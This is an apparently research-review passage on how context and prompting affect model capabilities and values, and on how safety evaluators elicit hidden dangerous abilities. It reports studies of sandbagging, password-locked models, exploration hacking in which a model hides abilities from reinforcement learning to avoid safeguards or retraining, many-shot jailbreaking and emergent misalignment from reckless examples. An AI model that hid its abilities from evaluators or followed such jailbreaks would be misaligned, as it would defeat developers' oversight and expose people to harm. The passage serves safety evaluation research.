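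Keeping experience in the context worked better when that experience stayed relevant. In web application tasks, where each action changes what the model faces next, both ACE and ordinary fine-tuning beat the untrained model at every sequence length, though success fell as the sequences grew. For facts that changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026, reinforcement learning on the weights worked best, while SDFT kept old knowledge well but had trouble replacing it. The paper concludes that prompt-based methods alone are insufficient in most of these settings. That conclusion is based on an 8-billion-weight model that answered without reasoning first, which may have more trouble using a long prompt than a leading model would.

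A developer can also revise the prompt and the weights together, as *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) did over a sequence of three tasks. The combination averaged 49% to 51% at the end, more than any version of reinforcement learning on the weights alone. Performance on the first task held up about equally well under all the methods, so the advantage came from learning the later tasks better.

### Unfamiliar games

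The best evidence that current models can learn by acting comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. Each game appears on a 64-by-64 grid and comes with no instructions, so the player has to find out what the actions do and what the goal is. Later levels combine the rules in harder ways. There are 25 public games, and *Schema* (2026) reports another 55 semi-private ones for official tests and 55 private ones for a competition.

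If a person completes a level in h actions and the agent takes a, the agent's score is about (h/a)². *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the example of a level that takes a person 10 actions and an agent 100, for which the agent scores 1%. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%. The count includes actions spent exploring, so an agent can't get a high score by trying everything until something works.

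*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 3 September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games when it carried forward only the notes it chose to keep. At the same reasoning effort, it scored 98.6% when the harness, the program that runs the model and determines what stays in its context, preserved its reasoning between actions. At slightly lower effort, the scores were 54.8% and 99.9%. By November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2's score also came from a run that preserved its reasoning.

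An earlier model showed the same dependence on context. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol kept its past reasoning and condensed older context. It completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. The Decoder reported ARC Prize's reply that official scores use one standard set-up to make comparisons between models fair.

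Astra's score came from both the model and the harness, because the harness added no information about the games and only kept what the model had worked out for itself. Constantin (2026) credited only the harness in the headline *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. Some of the improvement may also not have been learning. An agent that loses its reasoning after each move may still have the rules in its notes but have to plan the rest of the level again, and mistakes in replanning use up actions.

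These scores leave little doubt that leading models can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game by playing it, with their weights fixed. Smaller models mostly can't. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, in which a model infers a rule from worked examples, but 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. Some low scores may be due more to trouble with vision than to trouble with learning. When *DiG-bench* (2026) imitated five of the public games in text, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level. The same model had the smallest gain on Continual Learning Bench, so a model that can find the rules of a simple game won't necessarily learn from messier experience.

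Knowing the rules may be most of what an ARC-AGI-3 player needs. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) had Claude Opus 5 write each game's rules as small programs, starting from an empty file, and revise them when they failed. The model wrote 742 programs over the 25 public games and later withdrew 143. It then scored 100 on 23 games and at least 97.6 on the other two. In 22 games, unscored sessions came before the scored one, so the scores measure how well the agent used the rules, not how quickly it found them. They suggest that once the rules are in the context, the model can plan with skills it learned in training. Familiarity with the games may also have helped. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) warns that recent models may have seen the public games in training. This concern applies less to the official scores on the semi-private games.

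### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation for why a model's scores rise over repeated attempts needs its own control. To test for lucky successes, researchers can give a fresh copy of the model the same number of attempts without memory and compare the latest attempts, not the best ones. To test for facts, they can tell a fresh copy everything the experienced agent has found out. If the fresh copy immediately does as well, the facts explain the improvement. To test for a better policy, they can move the experienced agent to a setting where the same policy still works but the old facts are useless.

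Continual Learning Bench's poker domain would be a good place to do all of this, because the opponents follow fixed rules that a researcher can write out in full. Five copies of one model would play the same hands:

| What the copy has in its context | What its score measures |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Skill from training |
| Earlier hands with the results shuffled | Any effect of a long context without usable rewards |
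| The opponent's complete rules | The value of the facts |
| Earlier hands with the true results | Everything the model learned from experience |
| The rules and the earlier hands | Whether practice helps a model that already has the facts |

Each copy would play every hand once, so none would get extra attempts. Suppose the copy given nothing wins 2.6 big blinds per hand and the copy given shuffled results does no better. If the copy given the rules wins 7 and the copy given the true results wins 3, the model can use the facts but is bad at discovering them. If both of those copies win 7, the model is good at discovering the facts, and doing so explains its improvement. If the copy given both the rules and the true results wins 9, it has learned something from practice about how to play that it did not learn from the rules alone.

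The last result would be the strongest evidence for the supply view, but a defender of the selection view could say that the earlier hands only reminded the model of poker strategy it had learned in training. The researchers could test this objection by inventing a card game, so that the training text contained no strategy for it, and giving another copy of the model the rules and an expert's written advice. If the copy that had practised still played better than the one with the advice, and kept some of its advantage against a new opponent, it would have found a way of playing that was in neither its training text nor its instructions.

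## What a prompted test can show about a model's dangerous capabilities

In experiments like the one with the invented card game, researchers try to find out where a model's success came from. People who test a model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone attack a power grid or make a biological weapon, more often have to interpret a failure. They want to conclude that if they tried hard to get the model to do harm and failed, its users will fail too.

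*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), an account of Google DeepMind's safety plans, calls this inference naive because a malicious user may put in much more effort than the testers did. The inference still plays a large part in the plans. If a model scores low enough on tasks that stand in for the harmful ones, the developer can argue that the model is unable to cause severe harm and doesn't need costly safeguards.

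Let S(e) be the model's score with set-up e, which includes the prompt, any documents and tools, and the number of tokens the model may use. The testers try a set of set-ups T, and users have access to a set U. The inference holds only if

the highest S(e) in U ≤ the highest S(e) in T.

The testers' best score is a lower bound on what the model can do, because a set-up that nobody tried might do better. To rule out a danger, the testers need an upper bound, which failed attempts alone can't provide. A user might get a better result than the testers did because the user's prompt brings out an ability the model learned in training that the testers' prompts didn't, or because the user has something the testers lacked, such as a laboratory manual.

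A smaller problem is that testers can miss an ability by chance, even when users have exactly the same set-up. If 100 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3% per attempt (at 95% confidence). At that rate, a user who also made 100 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Abilities that testers fail to bring out

Researchers can't easily study how often tests miss an ability, since they don't know which abilities an ordinary model has failed to show. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, solved this by hiding abilities on purpose:

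1. They took a strong model and a much weaker one. For coding, these were a Deepseek model with 7 billion weights and a Pythia model with 1 billion.
2. They trained the strong model to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate the weak model when it didn't.
3. They tried to recover the strong performance without using the password.

The score with the password shows how much performance there was to recover. The main recovery method was fine-tuning on demonstrations, which are questions paired with good answers. On tasks that required long answers, such as coding and mathematics, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, took a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model little to learn from. Training on one group of subjects usually recovered performance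 on the others as well, even when each group had its own password.

One demonstration can't teach a model to program, so the fine-tuning must have brought out an ability that was already there. The number of parameters a developer has to train gives similar evidence. Fine-tuning was less reliable when the testers had less to work with.

| What the testers had | What they recovered |
|---|---|
| A few good demonstrations of coding or mathematics | Nearly all of the hidden performance |
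| Good explanations of mistakes in code | Much of it, but with a large gap remaining |
| Answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B | More than Llama 7B's own level, but often far less than the hidden level |
| Demonstrations from a subject outside the locked ones | Little |
| Rewards for right answers, starting from a model that sometimes got them right | Most of it, on coding and on explaining mistakes |
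| Rewards for right answers, starting from a model that hardly ever got them right | Less, and sometimes nothing |

The weak results with Llama 7B's answers matter most for abilities beyond those of human experts, because nobody can write good demonstrations of them. Testers could still reward right answers if they can recognise them, but a model that never produces one gets no reward. Greenblatt and colleagues also warn that real hidden abilities may be harder to bring out than password-locked ones, because a password lock can depend on a very simple rule. In a toy experiment, networks that had the lock from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as networks that got it later.

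In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which changes a model's internal vectors while it runs. According to the summary in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could both bring out hidden abilities, but only fine-tuning worked on code generation, and steering failed. A test that used only prompts would therefore have missed a programming ability that was in the weights.

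Le and colleagues then found a form of steering that does work. They compare the model's internal vectors when it answers honestly with those when it deliberately does badly, and take the direction v in which the two differ. They then replace each internal vector h with

h′ = h − (h · v)v + t\*v,

where v has length 1 and t\* is the honest value along v. The second term removes the old value in that direction and the third puts in the honest one. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, the value was −28 when the model was locked and 68 when it was unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until the value had moved about 61% of the way, to roughly 31, and then rose sharply. Setting the value to zero therefore wasn't enough in this model. Setting it to the honest value recovered between 94% and 101% of the hidden performance on science questions in eleven models, about as much as fine-tuning did.

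The method needs access to the model's internals and a few examples of honest answers, which the researchers got in these experiments by using the password. Honest answers to harmless science questions could bring out hidden knowledge of hazardous biology, which would be useful to testers. But when Le and colleagues tried to do without the password, they recovered only about 28% of the hidden performance on hazardous knowledge. The direction also depended on how the model had come to underperform, so testers couldn't reuse one from a model locked in a different way.

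Le and colleagues, following earlier work by Che and colleagues, call the result of changing a model's weights (fine-tuning) or its internal vectors (steering) an upper-bound estimate of capability. This estimate can be too low. Le and colleagues also tested a model with a second layer of protection called circuit-breaking, which scrambled its internal vectors whenever the password was missing. Fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the hidden performance and steering recovered none, but with the password in the prompt, the model was nearly as accurate as it had been before any locking. Testers who relied on fine-tuning would have wrongly concluded that the ability was mostly absent.

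A capable model might also resist the test. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) points out that a developer has a stronger argument that a model is safe if a dangerous ability does not appear even after reinforcement learning. But a model that recognises the purpose of the training could hide the ability so that the developer does not add safeguards or retrain it. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model tries, so an ability it never uses during training would stay hidden.

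### What a user's context can add

Fine-tuning on a few demonstrations addresses only the first problem, that an ability may be present but hidden. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has a capability if some "reasonable" prompt brings it out, meaning a prompt that doesn't itself provide the capability. For example, a reasonable prompt can ask for the work of a professional translator but can't include a French–English dictionary.

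This limit is sensible for finding out what training put in the weights, but it is wrong for a safety test, because users can paste in a dictionary. Gemini 1.5 Flash, for example, translated into Kalamang far better with the language materials in its context. A tester who gave it no documents would have concluded that it couldn't do the task. Fine-tuning it on one or two sentences would hardly have changed that conclusion, since they would contain very few of the language's words.

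Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning doesn't show how much a model would gain from tools or from a scaffold, a program that runs the model in a loop and organises its work. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, had already tried to measure such gains by asking how much more computing power would be needed in training to get the same improvement. If a model trained with an amount C does as well with the enhancement as a model trained with C′ does without it, the "compute-equivalent gain" is C′/C.

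| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Where |
|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 | A set of language tasks, with smaller gains elsewhere |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 | Many benchmarks |
| A web browser (WebGPT) | Over 13 | Answering factual questions |
| A calculator, search engine and other tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 | Facts, arithmetic and dates |
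| A scaffold that plans and learns from mistakes (LATS) | Over 10 | Short programming problems |

These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues took them from other people's experiments, and most are lower bounds for particular benchmarks. Toolformer and WebGPT also needed fine-tuning, though this cost only about 0.1% or less as much as the original training. The low cost matters for safety because people who can't afford to train a leading model can afford to improve one, and after the model's release they may find an improvement that the developer never tested. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggested a "safety buffer", in which protective measures start at a capability level below the one thought dangerous.

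More recent experiments vary how much a model can do before the test ends. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave six models far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks. They condensed the context when it grew long and let the models submit up to 999 answers. The weights stayed the same. The gains below are averages over the six models.

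| Benchmark | Usual limit in tokens | Extended limit | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (work on a command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

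The gain on FrontierMath is uncertain because the test used only 12 problems and the gain varied a lot between models. The gains in software engineering were small partly because the limits were already generous, and they don't rule out larger gains from a different scaffold.

Telling the model whether its answers were right made a large difference on some tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 points without it. The feedback gave the model one bit of outside information per attempt. McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any answer in a run was correct, and scores were lower on most benchmarks when they counted only the first or last answer. Which measure suits a safety test depends on whether the user can tell which answer is right. A hacker can see whether an attack worked, so credit for any success is fair, but an amateur with twenty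 different recipes for a toxin may have no safe way to find out which one is right.

Raising the token limit has the largest effects in computer security. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that about 8% of the tasks in its suite of short hacking exercises were solved only when models could use at least 10 million tokens. A harder exercise, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens. AISI also estimated the length of the tasks, in human working time, that models can complete 80% of the time. For the best models, this rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. AISI treats a score that is still rising when the test stops as a lower bound on the model's ability.

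AISI and the security company Irregular both found that older models gained less from the extra tokens on their private tasks. A token limit that was adequate for last year's model may therefore hide much more of what this year's model can do. Some evaluators keep a low limit for other reasons. AISI says that without its usual limit of 2.5 million tokens, models succeeded so often that it could no longer calculate these task lengths.

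It is less clear why extra tokens help. A model may use them to gather information about its target, learn from its errors, or just finish a job that takes many steps. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) reports the same difficulty with scaffolds. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, scaffolds that raised a given model's score also made it use more tokens, so the results don't show whether the extra tokens caused the improvement. An agent that gets further also has more to do, which by itself increases token use. The cause doesn't affect whether a user could do harm with a given set-up, but it affects which other set-ups are worth testing.

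### Whether an ability that depends on context is dangerous

"Emergent" abilities are absent in small models and present in large ones. Some researchers worried that larger models might unexpectedly acquire dangerous abilities in this way. Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024) studied emergent abilities in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* and drew a reassuring conclusion from the fact that many abilities depend on context.

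Lu and colleagues suspected that the larger models were only better at using their prompts. According to *Linkpost*, a forum summary of their 2023 preprint, they tested 18 models with 60 million to 175 billion weights on 22 tasks. In the crucial comparison, they removed in-context learning as far as possible by using models that had not been fine-tuned to follow instructions and giving them no solved examples. Only two of the 14 tasks on which others had reported emergence still showed it. In the published paper, they attribute the apparent emergence to a combination of in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language.

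The preprint presented this as a sign of "the complete lack of latent hazardous abilities" in language models. The published abstract is milder and says that people should not overestimate the models' capabilities. But the University of Bath's press statement on the study, *AI poses no existential threat to humanity*, called the models "inherently controllable, predictable and safe", though it acknowledged that people can misuse them.

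The experiments are good evidence about where the abilities in those models came from. They don't support the conclusion about hazards, because an ability that depends on context is still available to anyone who can supply the context. Users can choose a model trained to follow instructions, give it examples and paste in a manual. Lu and colleagues removed all of these, so they tested far fewer set-ups than users have. If a model can plan an attack only with detailed instructions, the ability may not be latent in the narrow sense, but a user with those instructions can still get the plan. In the preprint, they also count the user's control over the model as reassuring, but that control is part of the danger when the user is malicious.

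If abilities come from in-context learning, and that improves fairly steadily with size and training, developers are less likely to be surprised by the sudden appearance of a dangerous ability. It would also be harder for a model to do something dangerous when nothing in its context leads it there. However, the evidence for this comes from models of 2023 or earlier. The University of Bath also said in a statement that larger models were "highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills", but leading models have since worked out the rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games by playing them.

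### How evaluators decide when to stop

Nobody can test every set-up that a user might find. Shah and colleagues say testers should aim for the performance that a motivated attacker could reach with a comparable amount of prompting, fine-tuning and computing power. In one case they mention, tools and step-by-step reasoning improved performance on a security benchmark by up to 20 times. But there is always another way to improve a score, so testers can't tell from this aim when to stop. Testers could put in more effort than any likely attacker, but Shah and colleagues think this would probably be too conservative and a poor use of time. They call the right amount of effort an open question.

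Most current guidance matches testers' effort to particular attackers. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025) distinguishes three things about attackers: their skill at getting good results from a model, their knowledge of the subject and the computing power they can afford. AISI's testers try different prompts, provide tools such as a command line, generate several answers and choose the best, and have copies of the model criticise each other. They follow a checklist, run pilot studies and record what failed as well as what worked, so that other teams don't repeat the failures. For the hardest tasks, AISI now tests at several token limits and checks whether the model still solves more tasks as the limit rises.

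METR, a nonprofit that tests leading models, recommends at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools, along with the best scaffold available. Testers don't always have time for this. When METR had about ten days with OpenAI's o1 models in 2024, it couldn't confidently put an upper bound on their capabilities, because a little work on the scaffold had raised performance substantially and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

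Developers make similar commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one framework in which the developer promises to test with fine-tuning, teams of models and whatever tools "will maximize its performance", using resources matched to those of likely attackers. The paper scored this part of the framework at 75% and recommended that the developer state what resources it assumes attackers would have and how much computing power it would spend on fine-tuning. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether a model that fails a test would also fail for the attackers the test is meant to represent.

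The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union for outside testers, advises holding the prompt constant when testing whether it works better on one model than another. Testers who want to know the most a model can do may have to adapt the prompt to each model, because a prompt that suits one may hide the ability of another. In both cases, they should mark the answers in the same way. The guidance also warns that testers who keep adjusting a set-up to the same questions can end up with a score that overstates how well the model would do on new ones.

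### What the three views imply for a test

The views differ on what a low score leaves open, so each leads to a different test.

| | Prompts only select | Prompts can supply | A matter of degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main response to a low score | Better prompts, then fine-tuning on good demonstrations | Expert documents, tools and feedback | All of these, in increasing amounts |
| Use of long practice runs | To find out which trained skill fits | To let the model discover facts and methods | To see where the score levels off |
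| What the safety margin covers | Prompts the testers missed | Information the testers lacked | The further rise expected with more effort |
| When to retest the same weights | When someone finds a better way to elicit abilities | Also when useful new documents or tools appear | When users can go beyond the range tested |

A careful test of a dangerous capability that depends on specialist knowledge should include the documents that a likely attacker could get. The results on Kalamang and CL-bench make it unsafe to assume that these documents would only remind the model of what it already knew. If the selection view were right about a particular danger, testers wouldn't need the documents. Once good demonstrations and rewards in fine-tuning had stopped raising the score, they would have some reason to think that no prompt would do much better, except in cases like the circuit-broken model.

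Test results are harder to interpret when documents are added, because a person might succeed with the documents alone. Shah and colleagues mention trials in which people attempt a difficult task with a model's help. To separate the model's contribution from that of the documents, testers could give a harmless stand-in task to four groups of beginners. Suppose that 5% succeed unaided, 10% with the model, 30% with the documents and 60% with both. The model then adds 5 percentage points without the documents and 30 with them, so a trial without documents would greatly understate the risk from a user who has them.

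The supply view also calls for long practice runs with realistic feedback, because an attacker may be able to tell the model why an attempt failed. Testers can simulate this feedback with a safe copy of a computer network. Simulating it is much harder in biology, where it may come from weeks of laboratory work that nobody should carry out for a test. If a model fails a test without that feedback, the result is weak evidence that it would also fail for a user who can get it.

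On the third view, testers should measure how fast the score rises and set the margin accordingly. In AISI's hacking tests, the length of task the model could complete rose sevenfold, from 2 to 14 hours, as the token limit rose twentyfold. If this trend continued as a power law, ten times as many tokens would multiply the length by roughly 4.5. An attacker who used 500 million tokens per task might then manage tasks that take a person around 62 hours. The trend could flatten long before that, and AISI lists as an open question whether runs with low token limits can predict runs with high ones. But a developer who sets the danger level at 40 hours shouldn't treat the 14-hour result as a comfortable margin.

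Developers already use margins, but often define them by training. Shah and colleagues describe buffers measured in months or in "effective compute", a measure of how much a developer has put into training a model. With such a buffer, the developer tests again before the next model gets too close to a threshold. The buffer doesn't cover a model whose weights stay the same while tokens get cheaper, scaffolds improve and someone publishes a better manual. The old model should be retested after those changes. The margin should be larger if its weights are public, because a developer can restrict access to a model on its own servers when a retest goes badly, but can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

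## Whether examples in a prompt change a model's values or select a learned character

Developers train a language model to act as a helpful and harmless assistant, which changes its disposition more than its abilities. Examples in a prompt can undo some of this change. As with abilities, the question is whether the examples give the model new values or bring out a character it learned in training.

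On the selection view, a model learns to imitate the many kinds of people whose words appear in its training text, and the assistant is one more character. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes an argument by the writer Nostalgebraist that the assistant is an underspecified fictional character, which the model fills in with patterns from its training data. A prompt full of callous remarks makes a callous speaker more likely, so the model writes like one. On the supply view, enough examples can also produce conduct that matches nobody in the training text.

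If the examples in a prompt only select a learned character, no number of them should produce a stable mixture of traits that were never combined in training. Examples about money should also change what the model writes about friendship, because a character has attitudes on other subjects too. If the model instead learns a rule from the examples, new mixtures are possible, and the change may be limited to the subject of the examples.

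How long the new behavior lasts is a weaker test. The weights stay the same on both views, so the effect should end when the examples leave the context. While the examples remain, the selection view predicts that the model may drift toward other familiar characters, especially the assistant, and the supply view predicts that the new behavior will last as long as the model keeps using the examples.

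### How behaviour shifts as examples accumulate

Long contexts have room for hundreds of examples. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, found that hundreds of examples of undesirable behaviour could get the leading models of the time to behave the same way, and that the effect followed a power law. If p is the probability of the unwanted answer after n examples, the law has the form

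−log p = C n^(−α) + K,

where C, α and K are constants that researchers fit to the data. If α is 0.5, for instance, four times as many examples halve the first term.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, explain such curves as a change in the odds between two characters, the model's default and a target. Their formula for the target's log odds after N examples is

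log odds = b + γN^(1−α) + am.

Here b is the starting log odds, which is very low for a character that training has discouraged. The second term is the evidence from the examples, and because α is between 0 and 1, each new example adds less than the one before. The last term is the effect of activation steering, where m is the strength of the vector that researchers add. The probability of an answer that fits the target is 1/(1 + e^(−log odds)).

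Suppose that b is −12, γ is 1.5, α is 0.5 and there is no steering, so that the log odds are −12 + 1.5√N. (These numbers are only for illustration.)

| Examples | Log odds | Probability of an answer in character |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −12 | 0.0006% |
| 16 | −6 | 0.25% |
| 36 | −3 | 4.7% |
| 64 | 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 3 | 95.3% |
| 144 | 6 | 99.8% |

The first 36 examples raise the probability by less than 5 percentage points, and the next 64 raise it by about 90. The evidence doesn't speed up at any point. The first 16 examples add 6 to the log odds, while the 36 between 64 and 100 add only 3. The sharp turn comes from converting log odds to probabilities, which change fastest near even odds. A tester who stopped at 16 examples would see almost nothing. Without steering, the turning point is at

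N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)),

or 8² = 64 in this case. Steering that adds 3 to the log odds would move it to 36.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave the model up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers that fit a persona, then asked it whether various statements were something it would say. The five personas included a narcissist and someone who believes that life has no meaning. For steering strengths left out of the fitting, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities, and it also predicted the turning points well. However, the formula was fitted to averages over many prompts, and a yes or no to such a statement is a weak measure of a value.

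The formula describes a choice between two characters, but Bigelow and colleagues got similar results on a task with no character in it. The model had to label financial news with the words "positive", "neutral" and "negative" switched around, so it had to pick up a new mapping from the examples. If the same curve describes both selecting a character and learning a mapping, we can't tell from its shape which one happened. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, found that the shape doesn't even settle whether a model updates by Bayes' rule. They fitted four laws to seven instruction-tuned models, and the average errors ranged only from 0.160 to 0.168, with a non-Bayesian law slightly ahead.

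### Narrow examples and broad misconduct

A better test is whether narrow examples change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues first described emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Afonin and colleagues then reported that narrow examples in a prompt can do the same without changing the weights. They explain the effect as a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that telling the model to put the context first strengthened the effect.

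In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested which features of the context matter. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice, about either finance or extreme sports, then asked questions on other subjects. In one condition they presented the advice as examples of how the assistant answers, and in another they presented the same words as excerpts from documents. A judge model scored each answer, and human raters who checked a sample mostly agreed with it. The figures below are the share of misaligned answers to 35 questions unrelated to money, physical risk, medicine or crime. The last two rows come from a separate run.

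| In the context | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless advice as examples | 28.6% | 31.4% |
| The same advice as documents | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Reckless documents, with an instruction to continue in their manner | 54.3% | 54.3% |
| Safe documents, with the same instruction | 0% | 0% |

One question came from someone who felt isolated after moving abroad. After the examples, the model recommended cutting off the person's social support to force them to adapt, whereas after the documents it suggested learning the language gradually and building a community. None of the examples concerned loneliness, so the model's answer went well beyond a rule about investments or sports, as expected if examples select a learned character. Describing the character without giving examples could also produce misaligned answers, which suggests that the model had already learned how such a character would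 behave.

The difference between examples and documents also fits this view, because an assistant's past answers are evidence about what kind of assistant is speaking, while a quotation from somebody else's document is not. The results with an explicit instruction are weaker evidence about values. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction-following would explain them, since a model that follows an instruction to imitate reckless text will write recklessly.

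The results with financial advice are harder to explain if examples simply select a character. The difference between examples and documents was largest at two to eight examples and shrank in longer contexts, because Gemini refused more often. If every example were further evidence for the reckless character, the effect should have kept growing. Perhaps a long run of bad advice is also evidence that somebody is attacking the model.

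The effect also depended on the model. Grok 4.1 showed it less strongly than Gemini. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 did not show it at all, and several smaller open models showed no consistent effect even with 128 examples. Their training may have made the reckless character extremely unlikely from the start (a very low b in the formula for the log odds), or taught them not to treat such examples as a guide to their own conduct (a γ close to zero). Enough examples would eventually produce the character only in the first case.

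### Beliefs that shift through talking and reading

A model's stated opinions can change even when nobody gives it examples to imitate. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions before and after text built up in their contexts. In one condition, two models debated a moral dilemma or whether to answer a risky request. In another, a model read up to 80,000 words of political writing before answering survey questions on subjects such as gun control. The researchers also gave the models tasks in which the choice of a tool implied a position, as choosing a vegan restaurant might.

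| Model | Debate: changed answers | Debate: changed actions | Reading: changed answers | Reading: changed actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 6.7% | 15.6% |
| Grok 4 | Not tested | Not tested | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not tested | Not tested | 13.0% | 25.6% |

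GPT-5 changed 72.7% of its answers when another model tried to persuade it by presenting relevant facts. In these tests, most of the change in stated beliefs came in the first few rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on. When models read political texts, their answers generally moved toward the politics of the text. These models are now more than a year old. A model may also change its answer without changing its values, as a person who hears a good argument may reach a new conclusion from the same values.

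Geng and colleagues tested whether the models were responding to arguments by masking the sentences most relevant to each survey question. Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers after reading a selection of conservative texts, whether or not the 200 most relevant sentences were masked. The researchers conclude that the text's general framing matters more than specific information. That would support the selection view, because a conservative book makes a conservative speaker more likely on every subject. But Grok also changed 90% of its answers after reading only those 200 sentences, and 77% after reading only the top ten. For this model and these texts, either the relevant sentences or the rest of the book was enough to change most of the answers.

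Other experiments track how long a shift lasts within a conversation. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) set a value such as benevolence in the first turn only, then asked 100 questions. The effect faded toward neutral, whether the prompt had raised the value or lowered it. In *Model vs. User* (2026), a conversation that set universalism against power moved the model toward power for three or four turns. With one prompting method, the model had returned to universalism, its default, by the seventh turn. The same study found that even when nobody was trying to steer the model, its values started out strong and became milder over the conversation, moving toward the user's.

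These reversions fit the idea of a default character that returns when the evidence for another one is many turns old. But a model that had learned a new pattern from its prompt might also stop following it after 100 turns, so the reversions don't show which view is right.

*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) had models play personas with profiles from the World Values Survey. Even in the least stable model, only 6.4% of personas changed position after their first two conversations. Yet many personas with moderate profiles ended up closer to traditional values and a concern with survival than their profiles specified. Since later drift was rare, most of this shift probably happened at the start, which suggests that the models replaced an unusual mixture of values with a more familiar type. This is some evidence against the claim that a prompt can readily produce any character its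 writer describes.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) looks for drift away from the assistant character in a model's internal vectors. It compares these vectors as the model plays many roles and finds the main direction in which they differ, with the assistant toward one end. In three open models, conversations about philosophy and therapy most often moved the vectors away from the assistant end, while conversations about coding hardly moved them. In writing tasks, the vectors sometimes began further from that end and moved back toward it. This movement alone doesn't show that the model is selecting among learned characters, because a character that matched nobody in the training text would also have a position along the axis.

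### Whether alignment training masks skills or removes them

Petrov and colleagues argued from their work on prefixes that prompts can't steer a model toward new harmful behaviours. Since adversarial prompts do get aligned models to produce harmful text, they inferred that alignment training "just" masks the undesirable skills and doesn't remove them. The argument also implies, more reassuringly, that an attacker can't use a prompt to teach a model a harmful behaviour it never had.

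The inference depends on the strong claim that a prompt can't add a skill, which their proof doesn't establish for deep networks. The theory also may not apply to their examples of successful attacks, because the work they cite, by Zou and colleagues, places an automatically generated string after the user's request. A better reason to accept the conclusion for these attacks is that the strings are mostly gibberish, so it is hard to see what they could teach the model. The hundreds of worked examples in the experiments by Anil and colleagues, however, could teach it a good deal.

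Some harms need only ordinary skills. A model that can write a convincing villain can also write a cruel message, and removing the second ability would damage the first. Such skills almost certainly survive alignment training. This doesn't settle whether the disposition to cause harm also survives, hidden behind the assistant character, or whether the prompt has to build it again.

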